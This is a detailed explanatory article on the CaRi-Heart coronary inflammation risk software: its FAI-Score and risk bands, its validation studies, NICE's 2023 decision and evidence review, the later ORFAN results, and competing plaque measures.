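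Oikonomou and colleagues suggested two thresholds for acting on the FAI-Score. The lower was the 75th percentile in the right coronary or left anterior descending artery, or the 95th in the left circumflex. The upper was the 90th percentile in either of the first two arteries. They proposed responses ranging from lifestyle changes, to starting or strengthening a statin, to adding a drug such as colchicine. Because the thresholds are percentiles, at least a quarter of the reference group will reach the lower one, however inflamed or healthy the group is as a whole.

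The case for acting on a percentile is clearest in younger people. A 40-year-old with a very high FAI-Score may have little chance of dying of heart disease in the next eight years, because few people of that age do. Oikonomou and colleagues compare this patient with a young person who has inherited very high cholesterol. Doctors treat the cholesterol without waiting for the calculated risk to rise, because the harm builds up over decades. The comparison holds only if inflammation is as well established a cause of harm as cholesterol and can be treated as effectively, and the 2021 study tested neither condition.

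### Combining inflammation, plaque and risk factors

CaRi-Heart Risk is a percentage for the whole person. It combines the FAI-Scores with age, sex, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and the extent of coronary disease on the scan.

The 2021 model measured coronary disease with the modified Duke coronary artery disease index, which sorts patients into six grades by the number, severity and position of their narrowings. The lowest grade covers people with less than 50% narrowing, except those with at least two mild narrowings that include disease near the start of an artery. The highest covers people with a narrowing of 50% or more in the left main artery. About 83% of the Cleveland patients and 56% of those in Erlangen were in the lowest grade. (The published table swaps the two columns, as its own percentages show.) The plaque part of the model therefore did little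 to distinguish most patients from one another, and any differences in their risk scores had to come from the FAI-Score and the clinical factors.

The clinical factors were also fairly coarse. The study recorded high blood pressure and high cholesterol as present or absent, whereas QRISK3 uses the measurements themselves. A patient just over the threshold for high blood pressure would count the same as one far above it.

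### The 2021 test

The 2021 study covered 3,912 people, of whom 2,040 were scanned in Cleveland between 2008 and 2016 and 1,872 in Erlangen between 2005 and 2009. In its 2025 review, NICE wrongly describes this as "a German dataset". NICE also lists the Duke Activity Status Index, a questionnaire about physical fitness, among the factors in the comparison model, apparently confusing it with the Duke index of coronary disease.

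Oikonomou and colleagues used the same patients as CRISP-CT but reversed the hospitals' roles, fitting the risk model to the Cleveland patients and testing it on those in Erlangen. Testing a model at another hospital in another country is much better than testing it only on the patients it was fitted to. But the Oxford group already knew from CRISP-CT that the FAI predicted cardiac death in Erlangen, so the test was less independent than one on new patients would have been.

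In Cleveland the C-statistic for cardiac death within eight years was 0.809, after a correction for the advantage a model has on its own training data. Compared with a simpler model containing age, sex, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, CaRi-Heart Risk raised the C-statistic by 0.085 in Cleveland and by 0.149 in Erlangen. Some of that gain could have come from the plaque on the scan rather than from inflammation, but CaRi-Heart Risk still did better when the researchers added the Duke index to the simpler model.

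CaRi-Heart Risk put nearly a third of patients in a different risk category from the simpler model, with 611 (15.6%) moving to a higher category and 662 (16.9%) to a lower one. These figures do not measure how often CaRi-Heart is right. They are also a poor guide to how many decisions would change in an NHS clinic, where the doctor already has the CTCA report and does not rely on a model of six risk factors.

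The researchers also used decision curve analysis to weigh the benefit of finding people at risk against the harm of treating people unnecessarily. Suppose a doctor would treat anyone with at least a 5% risk. That doctor in effect accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each correct one, so the method counts each unnecessary treatment as one nineteenth of a correct one. If a score selects 100 people out of 1,000 and 15 of them would die without treatment, its net benefit is 15 minus 85/19, or about 10.5. If another score selects 120 people, of whom 12 would die without treatment, its net benefit is about 6.3. CaRi-Heart Risk had a higher net benefit than the simpler model at thresholds from 1% to 10%. This result is a calculation, and no patient in the study was treated because of a CaRi-Heart result.

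The small number of cardiac deaths, 74 across both hospitals, is a serious limitation. Half of the Cleveland patients had less than four and a half years of follow-up, so the eight-year estimate depends heavily on the minority with longer follow-up.

By the study's estimate, 99.3% of people with a CaRi-Heart Risk below 10% did not die of a cardiac cause within eight years. But only 2.4% of all the Cleveland patients had a recorded cardiac death during follow-up, so predicting no cardiac deaths at all would have been right for 97.6% of them.

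Oikonomou and colleagues report that, in the Cleveland data they used to build the model, it "moderately overestimated risk" among people with higher predicted risks. The model would therefore place some people near a treatment threshold above it when their actual risk was below it.

### The risk bands

CaRi-Heart sorts people into three bands by their eight-year risk of cardiac death. A risk below 5% is low or medium, a risk from 5% to just under 10% is high, and a risk of 10% or more is very high.

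An invented example shows how a hazard ratio changes a risk in a standard survival model. A 62-year-old man smokes and has high blood pressure and some plaque but no severe narrowing. With an average FAI-Score, his risk of dying of heart disease within eight years would be 3.5%, in the lowest band, and his chance of not dying of it would be 96.5%. If his actual score is associated with twice the rate of cardiac death, that chance falls to 0.965 × 0.965, or 93.1%. His risk is then 6.9%, in the high band. At three times the rate, his risk would be 10.1%, just inside the very high band.

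Inflammation does not always move a person into a different risk band. A 45-year-old woman whose risk is 0.4% with an average FAI-Score would have a risk of only 1.2% if her actual score were associated with triple the rate of death. A low score can also move a person down a band. Someone whose risk is 6% with an average score would have a risk of about 3% if their actual score were associated with half the rate of death.

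The bands make small differences look large. A patient at 4.9% and one at 5.1% have nearly the same risk, but the report calls the first patient's risk low or medium and the second's high. Readers also need to see the number beside the word "high", since at 5% about 95 people in 100 would not die of heart disease in the eight years.

### Cardiac death, over eight years or ten

The 2021 study counted sudden cardiac deaths and deaths with an immediate cardiac cause, such as a heart attack, heart failure or an abnormal heart rhythm. It did not count heart attacks that patients survived or fatal strokes.

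News reports have often described the risk as one of heart attacks. MobiHealthNews reported that an abnormal FAI was associated with as much as nine times the risk of a fatal heart attack, but the matching figure in CRISP-CT was for all cardiac deaths. The NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Oxford said in announcing the December 2026 recommendation that CaRi-Heart "can predict heart attacks a decade in advance". The percentage on the UK report is an estimate of how many people like the patient would die over the period. It is not the chance of having a heart attack, although a person with a high FAI-Score may well be more likely to have one, and it does not predict when an event will happen.

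The "decade" matches the US version, which Caristo Diagnostics (2026) describes as estimating the risk of cardiovascular mortality over ten years. That is a longer period, and cardiovascular mortality is normally a wider category than cardiac death because it includes fatal strokes.

NICE set out to evaluate a version of CaRi-Heart Risk that estimates the risk of cardiac death over eight years. This is the outcome and period given in NICE's scope of March 2026 and in the protocol completed that month by Coreva Scientific, the outside group assessing the evidence for NICE. The company's US announcement in July lists the UK among the countries where CaRi-Heart is available, but does not say that the ten-year score has replaced the eight-year one there.

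A doctor could not safely use the eight-year and ten-year scores interchangeably. Even if both predicted the same outcome, a 5% risk over eight years would become about 6.2% over ten at a constant death rate, and more if the rate rose with age. Applying the UK bands to a ten-year score would therefore put too many people in the higher categories.

The software also changes between releases. The review *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* says that a later study of the risk score used version 2.5, and Oikonomou and colleagues show retraining and recalibration on new international data as part of the system's design. Such updates could correct the overestimation at high risk, but they also mean that an older version's accuracy is only a guide to that of a newer one.

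### Regulatory standing in the UK, the EU and the US

CaRi-Heart has a UKCA mark for Great Britain and a CE mark under the EU's medical device regulation. Under both, it is in class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. An independent body must check the manufacturer's evidence and quality controls for devices in this class. The marks cover only people aged 30 to 80. According to NICE, under the instructions for use, doctors should not base a diagnosis mainly on the CaRi-Heart report or use it in place of the standard CTCA report. The company also sells CaRi-Heart in Switzerland and Australia.

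Caristo announced on 29 July 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted CaRi-Heart De Novo authorisation. According to HCPLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation* (2026), this route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated purpose. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market by another route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but CaRi-Heart had no such predecessor. De Novo authorisation creates a new category of device, and later competitors can apply by showing that their products are equivalent.

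CaRi-Heart's stated purpose is to measure coronary inflammation and estimate the risk of death, so studies of measurement and prediction can meet the requirement for authorisation. HCPLive reports that Caristo's application relied on validation in large groups of patients, including results in the Lancet. Caristo did not need a trial showing that doctors' use of CaRi-Heart helped patients live longer.

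## Why NICE did not recommend CaRi-Heart in 2023

On 9 March 2023 NICE decided that the NHS should not use CaRi-Heart while researchers gathered further evidence. Hospitals could use it only in research, to predict cardiac risk in people with suspected coronary artery disease, "while treatment strategies to reduce coronary inflammation and cardiac death are identified". The software's future therefore depended partly on finding treatments, not just on better predictions.

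The decision applied to the NHS, not to private clinics. In its January 2023 draft, NICE had called CaRi-Heart "not recommended for use". It added "in the NHS" after Caristo pointed out that private patients could already buy the analysis. NICE renumbered the guidance from HTE4 to HTG663 in December 2025 without changing its content.

NICE was still piloting early value assessments when it began this one in July 2022. The committee met on 16 December and reached its decision by consensus, according to NICE's *Diagnostics Advisory Committee (DAC) meeting minutes* (2022). Seven cardiologists and radiologists joined the 11 standing members for this topic, along with one lay member. One of the cardiologists had used CaRi-Heart for a handful of private patients. Another worked for the Oxford hospital trust that had public funding to evaluate it. Both declared these interests, and NICE let them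 take part.

### The external review

NICE commissioned an outside group, led by Kleijnen Systematic Reviews in York, to assess the evidence. Westwood, Armstrong and colleagues later published the review as *A cloud-based medical device for predicting cardiac risk* in *Health Technology Assessment* (2024). They searched 24 databases up to October 2022, found 3,230 different references and read 50 in full. Only one study qualified, the 2021 test of CaRi-Heart Risk by Oikonomou and colleagues. CRISP-CT did not qualify because it tested the FAI rather than CaRi-Heart Risk.

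A statistician assessed the 2021 study with PROBAST, a standard checklist for studies of prediction models, and rated it at high risk of bias. This rating means that the study's methods could have made the model look better than it is, not that the result is wrong. The reviewers gave several reasons:

- The Erlangen patients, on whom the study tested the model, had already featured in CRISP-CT.
- There were too few deaths for a stable model. The reviewers counted about eight predictors, which gave six cardiac deaths per predictor in Cleveland and about three in Erlangen.
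- The study did not publish the model's equation or show its calibration in Erlangen.
- It did not justify the risk bands it used to count how many patients changed category.
- The simpler model it used for comparison left out the findings of the CTCA.

The reviewers also objected that the study excluded 327 people from the two groups, mostly because of poor images. In a hospital, these patients would have a scan but no CaRi-Heart result, so the reviewers wanted the study to count them as failures. That would give a failure rate of about 8%, whereas Caristo said the product's technical failure rate was below 3%.

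The number of patients who change risk category depends heavily on the choice of risk bands. Oikonomou and colleagues used four bands and found that nearly a third of patients changed category. Westwood and colleagues merged the two lowest, leaving the three bands used in the CaRi-Heart report. By their figures, 17% of patients changed category, with 375 moving up and 304 moving down. Of the 3,912 patients, 53 (1.4%) moved from a risk below 5% to one above 10%. Much of the movement in the original study was therefore between the two lowest bands, which CaRi-Heart combines.

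Caristo contested the review in NICE's *Early value assessment*, a table of comments with the reviewers' replies. The main dispute was over the Erlangen patients. Caristo said that nobody had trained a prediction model on them. It said that CRISP-CT had used them only to find a cut-off for the FAI, that CaRi-Heart does not use this cut-off, and that European regulators had accepted the patients as an independent test. The reviewers replied that CRISP-CT had already analysed the FAI in these patients together with most of the factors now in CaRi-Heart Risk. Findings from that analysis could have shaped the later model.

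The committee was uncertain whether the test was truly external. Caristo also said that regulators had seen extensive unpublished data before granting the CE mark. The reviewers replied that they could not assess information they had not received, and that a CE mark is only an entry requirement for a NICE assessment.

Westwood and colleagues looked more briefly at other research on the FAI. One review, which they rated at high risk of bias, pooled five studies and found that people with a high FAI around the right coronary artery had adverse cardiac events at about twice the rate of others (hazard ratio 2.15, 1.67 to 2.77). A study of 381 people having invasive angiography, which Westwood's team rated at low risk of bias, found no clear link between the density of the fat around the artery and major cardiac events. Its researchers suggested that the results differed because their patients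 had more severe disease. If so, the measure may be most useful in people at low or intermediate risk.

### A comparison unlike UK practice

The committee accepted that CaRi-Heart was likely to improve the prediction of cardiac death. It was less sure that CaRi-Heart would improve on an NHS cardiologist's prediction. The clinical experts said that UK doctors consider the CTCA images alongside the patient's risk factors, and may also use a calcium score, or QRISK3 if the scan shows no disease.

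Suppose a patient has few risk factors but a 60% narrowing in one artery. The simpler model in the 2021 study would leave out the narrowing and give a low risk. CaRi-Heart Risk would include it and give a higher risk, even if the fat around the arteries showed no inflammation. In the study, this patient would count as one whom CaRi-Heart had moved to a higher category, but a cardiologist would already know about the narrowing from the ordinary report.

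The same study contains some evidence that the score adds information to that report. In Erlangen, each extra point of CaRi-Heart Risk was associated with a 4% higher rate of cardiac death (hazard ratio 1.04, 1.03 to 1.06) after adjustment for the extent of disease, high-risk plaque features and the volume of fat around the heart. (NICE's guidance mistakenly lists these scan findings as part of the simpler model.) But this analysis cannot show how many patients a UK doctor would have judged differently with the score.

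The 2021 study also gave no separate results for people whose CTCA showed no disease. The experts thought that CaRi-Heart would help these people most, because they might otherwise go without treatment. The study reported similar results for people with and without obstructive disease, using a threshold of 50% narrowing, but its mildest category included narrowings of up to 30%.

The experts added that doctors often underdiagnose heart disease in women, so an objective score could make access to treatment fairer if it worked equally well for everyone. In the 2021 study, the link between the score and cardiac death was similar in women and men. Results by ethnic group came only from Cleveland, where the estimate for people who were neither white nor black was too imprecise to establish a link (hazard ratio 1.22, 0.99 to 1.51).

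A patient expert warned that a high-risk result could make someone anxious, but thought it could help if it came with clear information about treatment. The clinical experts said doctors were used to giving such results, and that a numerical result might encourage people to take their medication. The Society and College of Radiographers, commenting on the external review, pointed out that patients may see a report in the NHS App before they speak to a doctor, and asked how Caristo would explain the results to patients.

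### Which treatment should follow a high result?

Caristo suggested that people whose CTCA showed no disease could start a statin, those with non-obstructive disease could take a higher dose, and those with obstructive disease could add a drug such as colchicine. The case for treatment was therefore clearest for the people doctors considered at lowest risk. Those at highest risk would usually be taking a statin already, and no established treatment targeted coronary inflammation.

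Colchicine was not licensed in the UK for this purpose, and NICE did not recommend it. Westwood and colleagues found 27 reviews of trials in people with coronary disease and described one in detail, which covered 12 trials and 13,073 patients. Colchicine reduced repeat heart attacks by about 22% and strokes by about half, but had no clear effect on cardiovascular death (risk ratio 0.75, 0.40 to 1.43). Caristo had proposed the drug for the highest-risk patients, but it had not been shown to prevent the outcome that CaRi-Heart predicts. None of the trials had selected patients for coronary inflammation. The reviewers found one ongoing trial that did, with only 40 participants.

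The experts also discussed PCSK9 inhibitors and inclisiran, which are newer cholesterol-lowering drugs. These drugs are expensive, so the experts wanted better evidence that they would reduce cardiac events and deaths in this group.

Even for statins, the potential gain was reduced because many patients were already taking them. In the 2021 study, 40% of the Cleveland patients and 35% of the Erlangen patients were on a statin at the time of the scan. The committee noted that people sent for a CTCA often have other conditions that call for a statin, and it was unclear what more a doctor could offer them.

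NICE was also about to widen access to statins. In draft guidance from January 2023, it said that doctors could consider them for people with a ten-year risk below 10%. In the consultation on CaRi-Heart, Caristo argued that this strengthened its case, because doctors would need a way to decide which of these lower-risk people to treat. NICE replied that the change could instead weaken the case, because if more people took statins anyway, CaRi-Heart would alter treatment for fewer of them.

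### Does a risk test need its own trial?

The reviewers found no study of whether CaRi-Heart changed doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. Caristo said an evaluation in four NHS hospital trusts was already showing changes in treatment, mostly among people whom doctors would otherwise have considered low risk. The committee expected the evaluation to answer part of the question, but had no results to judge.

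Caristo argued that a trial large enough to show a reduction in deaths would take five to ten years, and that treatments might change in the meantime. It also said that a test that selects people for a proven treatment does not usually need such a trial, and that QRISK3 had never had one. The reviewers replied that nobody was asking the NHS to adopt QRISK3 as a new product with new costs.

The committee accepted much of Caristo's practical argument and agreed that researchers could use linked evidence, which combines separate studies of prediction, treatment changes and treatment effects. But it found that the evidence on treatment effects was missing, because no study had shown that choosing treatment based on coronary inflammation reduced heart attacks or deaths. NICE questioned whether a drug would work equally well in people whose risk came mainly from inflammation and those whose risk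 came mainly from narrowed arteries.

This objection is stronger for colchicine than for statins. Two analyses of the same 27 statin trials found that the drugs reduced major vascular events at every level of conventional risk, although the reviewers had doubts about the methods. The reduction for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol was about a fifth in most risk groups and about a third in people at the lowest risk. People with inflamed arteries would therefore probably gain some benefit from statins. But a cost model has to include the size of that benefit, and no trial had measured it in people selected by CaRi-Heart.

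### Price and the missing cost model

Caristo had not set a price for the NHS. Private patients paid £495 per scan, which covered the analysis, the report and training for clinicians. At that price, testing the roughly 300,000 people who have a CTCA in England each year would cost about £149 million, before any extra appointments or drugs. Caristo said it would offer the NHS a discount, but NICE concluded that the cost of using CaRi-Heart while evidence accumulated could still be substantial.

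Early value assessments did not include a full cost-effectiveness model, and the data would not have supported one. Westwood and colleagues instead described how a model could work. It would divide patients by CTCA result into those with no disease, non-obstructive disease and obstructive disease, then use CaRi-Heart to split each group into three risk bands. Each of the nine resulting groups would have its own treatment, and the model would estimate their cardiac events, costs and QALYs over a lifetime. Nobody had published how many people would fall into each group, how their treatment would change or how much they would benefit.

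University of Oxford economists led by Apostolos Tsiachristas, one of the review's seven authors, were already building a model. It covered eight years and did not separate patients by CTCA result. The clinical experts preferred a lifetime model with the three CTCA groups. The time span matters because someone who avoids a cardiac death at 60 may live for decades, and an eight-year model would leave out most of that gain.

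Westwood and colleagues also doubted that a risk test could prove cost-effective if statins worked equally well in everyone, since doctors could treat more people without testing. This is only partly right, because a test can still identify the people who would benefit most. If a statin prevents a fifth of events, it prevents 40 among 1,000 people with a 20% risk but only 10 among 1,000 people with a 5% risk. But statins are cheap, and offering one to everyone might be better value than paying hundreds of pounds per person to decide who should have it.

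### The four research questions

NICE asked for research on four questions:

1. How do outcomes change for people who have CaRi-Heart testing and appropriate treatment?
2. How do the results affect doctors' decisions, compared with standard UK practice?
3. What does using CaRi-Heart cost the NHS, including training, implementation and later care?
4. How well does CaRi-Heart predict cardiac risk in a UK population, particularly in women, people from different ethnic backgrounds and people with no coronary artery disease on CTCA?

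To answer the second question, NICE wanted researchers to compare CaRi-Heart with a doctor's combined assessment of the CTCA and risk factors, plus QRISK3 for people whose scan showed no disease. The British Cardiovascular Society, the only organisation besides Caristo to comment on the draft, said it understood the recommendation and looked forward to more research.

Caristo agreed with most of this programme. It expected first results on doctors' decisions by the end of March 2023. Results on prediction in UK patients would follow in the next quarter from ORFAN, a large Oxford-led study of people who have had a CTCA. Caristo maintained that researchers could only model how acting on a risk score would affect patients' outcomes. The external reviewers disagreed, and thought the best design was a trial that randomly assigned patients, or whole hospitals, to CTCA with or without CaRi-Heart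 and then tracked the patients' outcomes.

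## How well CaRi-Heart predicts cardiac death (2024 to 2026)

Caristo had expected results on prediction in UK patients by mid-2023, but they appeared in the Lancet on 29 May 2024. *Inflammatory risk and cardiovascular events in patients without obstructive coronary artery disease* (Chan, Wahome and colleagues, 2024) reports on ORFAN, the Oxford-led study of people who had a CTCA in ordinary NHS care. The researchers counted events among 40,091 people without using CaRi-Heart, and ran CaRi-Heart on the scans of 3,393 people whom they could follow for longer.

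### Most cardiac deaths followed a scan without obstructive disease

The 40,091 people had their scans at eight UK hospitals between 2010 and 2021. Chan and colleagues followed them through national records for a median of 2.7 years. They counted disease as obstructive if an artery had narrowed by at least 70%, or the left main artery by at least 50%. Major adverse cardiac events (MACE) meant a heart attack, new heart failure or cardiac death.

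| | Without obstructive disease | With obstructive disease |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32,533 (81.1%) | 7,558 (18.9%) |
| People with MACE | 2,857 (66.3% of the total) | 1,450 (33.7%) |
| Cardiac deaths | 1,118 (63.7% of the total) | 636 (36.3%) |
| Share of the group who had a cardiac death | 3.4% | 8.4% |

People with obstructive disease were about 2.4 times as likely to die of a cardiac cause as people without it. But the group without it was 4.3 times as large, so it had about 1.8 times as many cardiac deaths.

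Much of the difference in individual risk came from age and other illness. After the researchers adjusted for these, drugs and earlier heart disease, people with obstructive disease had a 42% higher rate of cardiac death than those without it (hazard ratio 1.42, 1.28 to 1.59). Treatment of their narrowed arteries may also have reduced the gap.

The table does not show how many events could have been avoided with better prevention. New heart failure has causes other than coronary disease, and 57% of the 40,091 people were on a statin.

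### Testing the software on UK patients

The 3,393 people had their scans between 2010 and 2015 at the Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals, specialist heart and lung centres in London. Over a median follow-up of 7.7 years, 339 people (10.0%) died of cardiac causes and 706 (20.8%) had MACE. The 2021 test of CaRi-Heart Risk included only 74 cardiac deaths.

Analysts in Oxford ran version 2.5 of the software and locked the results before anyone linked them to the deaths. The risk model had been fitted to patients in Cleveland and was not retrained. ORFAN addressed two of the objections that NICE's reviewers had raised in 2023, because it included new patients and more deaths. Poor image quality ruled out 74 scans, about 2%, which is consistent with Caristo's claimed failure rate of under 3% and lower than the reviewers' estimate of 8%.

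A higher FAI-Score in any of the three arteries was associated with more cardiac deaths. Chan and colleagues adjusted for diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, drugs, earlier procedures and the degree of narrowing. After these adjustments, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with a 30% higher rate of cardiac death for the left anterior descending artery (hazard ratio 1.30, 1.22 to 1.40), 43% for the left circumflex (1.43, 1.32 to 1.55) and 25% for the right coronary (1.25, 1.17 to 1.34).

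The ratios were similar in people without obstructive disease. They also held among the 1,678 people with no plaque or only minimal narrowing, the group NICE's clinical experts had thought CaRi-Heart would help most.

To find out what CaRi-Heart Risk adds to the information doctors already have, the researchers started with QRISK3. They then added CAD-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade narrowing on a CTCA, and finally CaRi-Heart Risk.

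| AUC for cardiac death over ten years | Everyone | Without obstructive disease | With obstructive disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 0.831 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| QRISK3 and CAD-RADS | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.732 |
| QRISK3, CAD-RADS and CaRi-Heart Risk | 0.854 | 0.816 | 0.773 |

Among people without obstructive disease, QRISK3 and the CAD-RADS grade together would rank a person who died of cardiac causes above one who did not in about 79 out of 100 pairs. Adding CaRi-Heart Risk raises this to about 82. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017), but it is small. The gain for MACE in the same people was smaller, from 73.4 to 74.8 out of 100 pairs.

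The gains in the 2021 study were much larger, but they were measured against a simple model with six risk factors. QRISK3 is a stronger model, so it leaves less room for improvement. Chan and colleagues wrote that it did better than they had expected, probably because its developers had used NHS records from the same source and period. That would give QRISK3 a slight advantage over CaRi-Heart in this test.

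The QRISK3 calculator normally uses a patient's blood pressure reading, but the paper lists blood pressure treatment among the inputs and not the reading. This may also have put QRISK3 at a disadvantage.

The handling of missing data could have made both scores look more accurate than they are. Some records lacked smoking status, and the researchers filled the gaps partly from smoking-related diseases, including circulatory diseases, recorded by the end of follow-up. Some of these diseases would have developed after the scan. If the risk scores used the filled-in values, they included information that no doctor could have had on the day of the scan. The size of the effect depends on how many records lacked smoking status.

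ORFAN also had no blood tests for C-reactive protein, so it could not establish whether CaRi-Heart predicts better than this cheaper measure of inflammation.

### The hazard ratio of 29.8

The largest hazard ratio in the ORFAN abstract is 29.8, for cardiac death (13.9 to 63.9). It compares people whose FAI-Score was in the top quarter in all three arteries with people whose score was in the bottom quarter in all three. The paper calls an artery "inflamed" if its score is in the top quarter. Readers can estimate how many people died in each group from the numbers printed under the survival curves.

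| FAI-Scores | People | Cardiac deaths (approximate) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three arteries in the bottom quarter | 558 | 6 (1%) | 1 (reference) |
| One artery in the top quarter | 328 | 45 (14%) | 13.0 (5.85 to 28.8) |
| Two arteries in the top quarter | 329 | 63 (19%) | 20.4 (9.35 to 44.7) |
| All three arteries in the top quarter | 494 | 122 (25%) | 29.8 (13.9 to 63.9) |

These four groups contain 1,709 people. The other 1,684, about half of the patients, had no artery in the top quarter but at least one above the bottom quarter. A typical patient is in this middle half, which the comparison leaves out.

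The ratio is so high largely because very few people in the reference group died. Across all 3,393 patients, 10% had a cardiac death, and people with three inflamed arteries had about two and a half times that average risk. The small number of deaths in the reference group also explains the wide confidence interval. Two more deaths in that group would have cut the ratio to about 22.

The raw counts give a ratio of similar size, so the 29.8 does not appear to be adjusted for smoking, diabetes or plaque, which a doctor would already know about. In the left anterior descending artery alone, adjusting for risk factors, drugs, earlier procedures and narrowing reduced the hazard ratio per standard deviation from 1.67 to 1.30.

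Age is a further problem. The researchers did not adjust the FAI-Score results separately for age and sex, because the score already takes both into account. But the 2021 reference curves show that FAI-Scores rise with age, so people with high scores will tend to be older.

The survival curves suggest that the groups did differ in this way. Among the 494 people with three inflamed arteries, about 94 dropped out of the count within four years without a cardiac death, compared with 8 of the 558 in the reference group. Most had probably died of something else, since everyone was scanned by 2015 and the records ran to March 2021, more than four years later. The group with high scores therefore seems to have been older or in worse health generally, which would also explain some of its excess cardiac deaths.

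For the same comparison, the ratio was 18.5 (7.91 to 43.7) in people without obstructive disease. By the same count, about 43 of 274 people (16%) with three inflamed arteries died of cardiac causes, compared with 5 of 538 (1%) in the reference group.

### Calibration

The 29.8 figure is for the FAI-Score. A doctor deciding on treatment would more likely look at CaRi-Heart Risk, and would need its percentages to be accurate. Chan and colleagues reported "excellent alignment" between predicted and observed events, both overall and in people without obstructive disease.

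ORFAN also tested the three risk classes, which were based on the FAI-Score in each artery as well as on the percentage. People in the very high class had 6.75 times the rate of cardiac death of those in the low or medium class (5.17 to 8.82). Among people without obstructive disease, the ratio was 4.56 (3.17 to 6.56).

| Class, and the eight-year risk it stands for | Cardiac deaths within eight years, without obstructive disease | Cardiac deaths within eight years, with obstructive disease |
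|---|---|---|
| Low or medium (below 5%) | 45 of 1,621 (2.8%) | 17 of 183 (9.3%) |
| High (5% to below 10%) | 31 of 495 (6.3%) | 28 of 167 (16.8%) |
| Very high (10% or more) | 60 of 524 (11.5%) | 122 of 389 (31.4%) |

*The true eight-year risks are somewhat higher, because follow-up ended earlier for many people.*

Among people without obstructive disease, the share who died fell within the stated range in every class. This is good evidence for the software in the people a new risk score would help most.

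The findings for patients with obstructive disease are confusing. Chan and colleagues wrote that the classification appeared to overestimate risk in these patients, and NICE repeated the remark in its 2025 review. The researchers' explanation is that the CTCA led to stents, surgery and stronger drugs, which prevented some of the predicted deaths. Yet more than 9% of those classed as low or medium risk had a cardiac death within eight years, although that class means a risk below 5%, so by that measure the classification underestimated their risk. The researchers may have compared deaths with each person's predicted percentage, which need not match the range for the class. In either case, a "low or medium" classification would be poor grounds for reassuring a patient with a severely narrowed artery.

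Of the 2,640 people without obstructive disease, the software classed 1,019 (39%) as high or very high risk, and they accounted for 91 of the 136 cardiac deaths (67%). The other third of the deaths occurred among people it had classed as low or medium risk. About nine in ten of those in the high or very high classes had no recorded cardiac death in the eight years.

CaRi-Heart may be less well calibrated at other hospitals than at these two. The 3,393 patients were a high-risk group, and 61% had high blood pressure, compared with 42% of the 40,091. Their scans are also more than ten years old, and statins have become more widely used since then, so the predicted risks could be too high for patients today.

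### Soft plaque as a rival measure

ORFAN tested CaRi-Heart against a grade of narrowing. A tougher comparison is with the soft plaque that the FAI may partly reflect.

Soft, fatty plaque looks darker than other plaque on CT, so researchers call it low-attenuation plaque. *Low-Attenuation Noncalcified Plaque on Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography Predicts Myocardial Infarction* (Williams, Kwiecinski and colleagues, 2020) measured it in 1,769 people with chest pain from the SCOT-HEART trial. The researchers counted plaque below 30 HU as low-attenuation and divided its volume by the volume of the artery. Over a median of 4.7 years, 41 people had a fatal or non-fatal heart attack. People in whom this plaque took up more than 4% of the artery had heart attacks at nearly five times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.65, 2.06 to 10.5). The researchers chose the 4% cut-off from the same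 data, so the ratio is probably too high.

Low-attenuation plaque also predicted heart attacks better than a risk score, a calcium score or obstructive disease. Among people with non-obstructive disease, those above the cut-off had heart attacks at 6.61 times the rate of people with normal arteries (1.91 to 22.82). Those below the cut-off had no clear increase. So this measure, too, identifies people at higher risk among those a hospital might discharge.

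According to Qin and colleagues, researchers found that the density of the surrounding fat did not improve discrimination beyond low-attenuation plaque in patients from RAPID-CTCA, a UK trial of early CTCA. Qin and colleagues present this as evidence independent of the developer, although they could not check the researchers' declarations of interest. They judge the independent evidence for Caristo's approach to be weaker than the company-linked evidence.

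The RAPID-CTCA result casts doubt on the idea behind CaRi-Heart more than it tests CaRi-Heart itself. The trial enrolled people who came to emergency departments with acute chest pain and a possible heart attack, and it mainly measured what happened to them within a year (Gray, Roobottom and colleagues, 2021, *Early computed tomography coronary angiography in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*). CaRi-Heart estimates risk over eight years, usually for people referred to a clinic with stable pain. A heart attack already under way may also alter the fat around the artery.

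The RAPID-CTCA researchers also used a different measure, the density of the fat around the arteries, rather than the FAI-Score or CaRi-Heart Risk. The FAI-Score's corrections might reveal a signal that isn't visible in the uncorrected density.

The Oxford group has responded to the plaque objection with its own data. In ORFAN, adjusting the risk model for the volumes of calcified and non-calcified plaque had little effect on its performance. In a larger study in 2026, adding the FAI-Score to these two volumes improved the AUC. Neither analysis tested low-attenuation plaque separately, though its correlation with non-calcified plaque as a whole was 0.88 in SCOT-HEART. The group's stronger argument is that FAI-Scores also predicted deaths in people with no visible plaque, whose plaque measurements would all be zero.

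Other research supports a link between fat density and later heart attacks but doesn't settle which measure is better. *Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Attenuation in Patients With Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2023) compared 66 people who had a heart attack or unstable angina within two years of a CTCA with 132 similar people who did not. Fat around the plaques that later caused the event averaged −63.8 HU, compared with −68.8 HU around other plaques in the same patients and −69.6 HU around plaques in people who had no event. But the plaques that caused events also contained more low-attenuation material.

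The independent evidence does not include a test of the product, because neither the RAPID-CTCA analysis nor the 2023 comparison used CaRi-Heart Risk. Qin and colleagues mention one more group of patients in whom it predicted events, but a founder and an employee of Caristo co-wrote the study of that group.

### The JAMA Cardiology study of November 2026

*Assessment of Coronary Inflammatory Risk From Noncontrast Cardiac Computed Tomography* (Chan, Gissler and colleagues, 2026) appeared in JAMA Cardiology on 11 November 2026, three weeks before NICE's recommendation. It covers 19,110 people from ten UK hospitals, followed for a median of 6.7 years. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's announcement the same day, *Standard non-contrast CT scans reveal hidden coronary inflammation, research shows*, was about scans without dye, a type of scan CaRi-Heart does not use.

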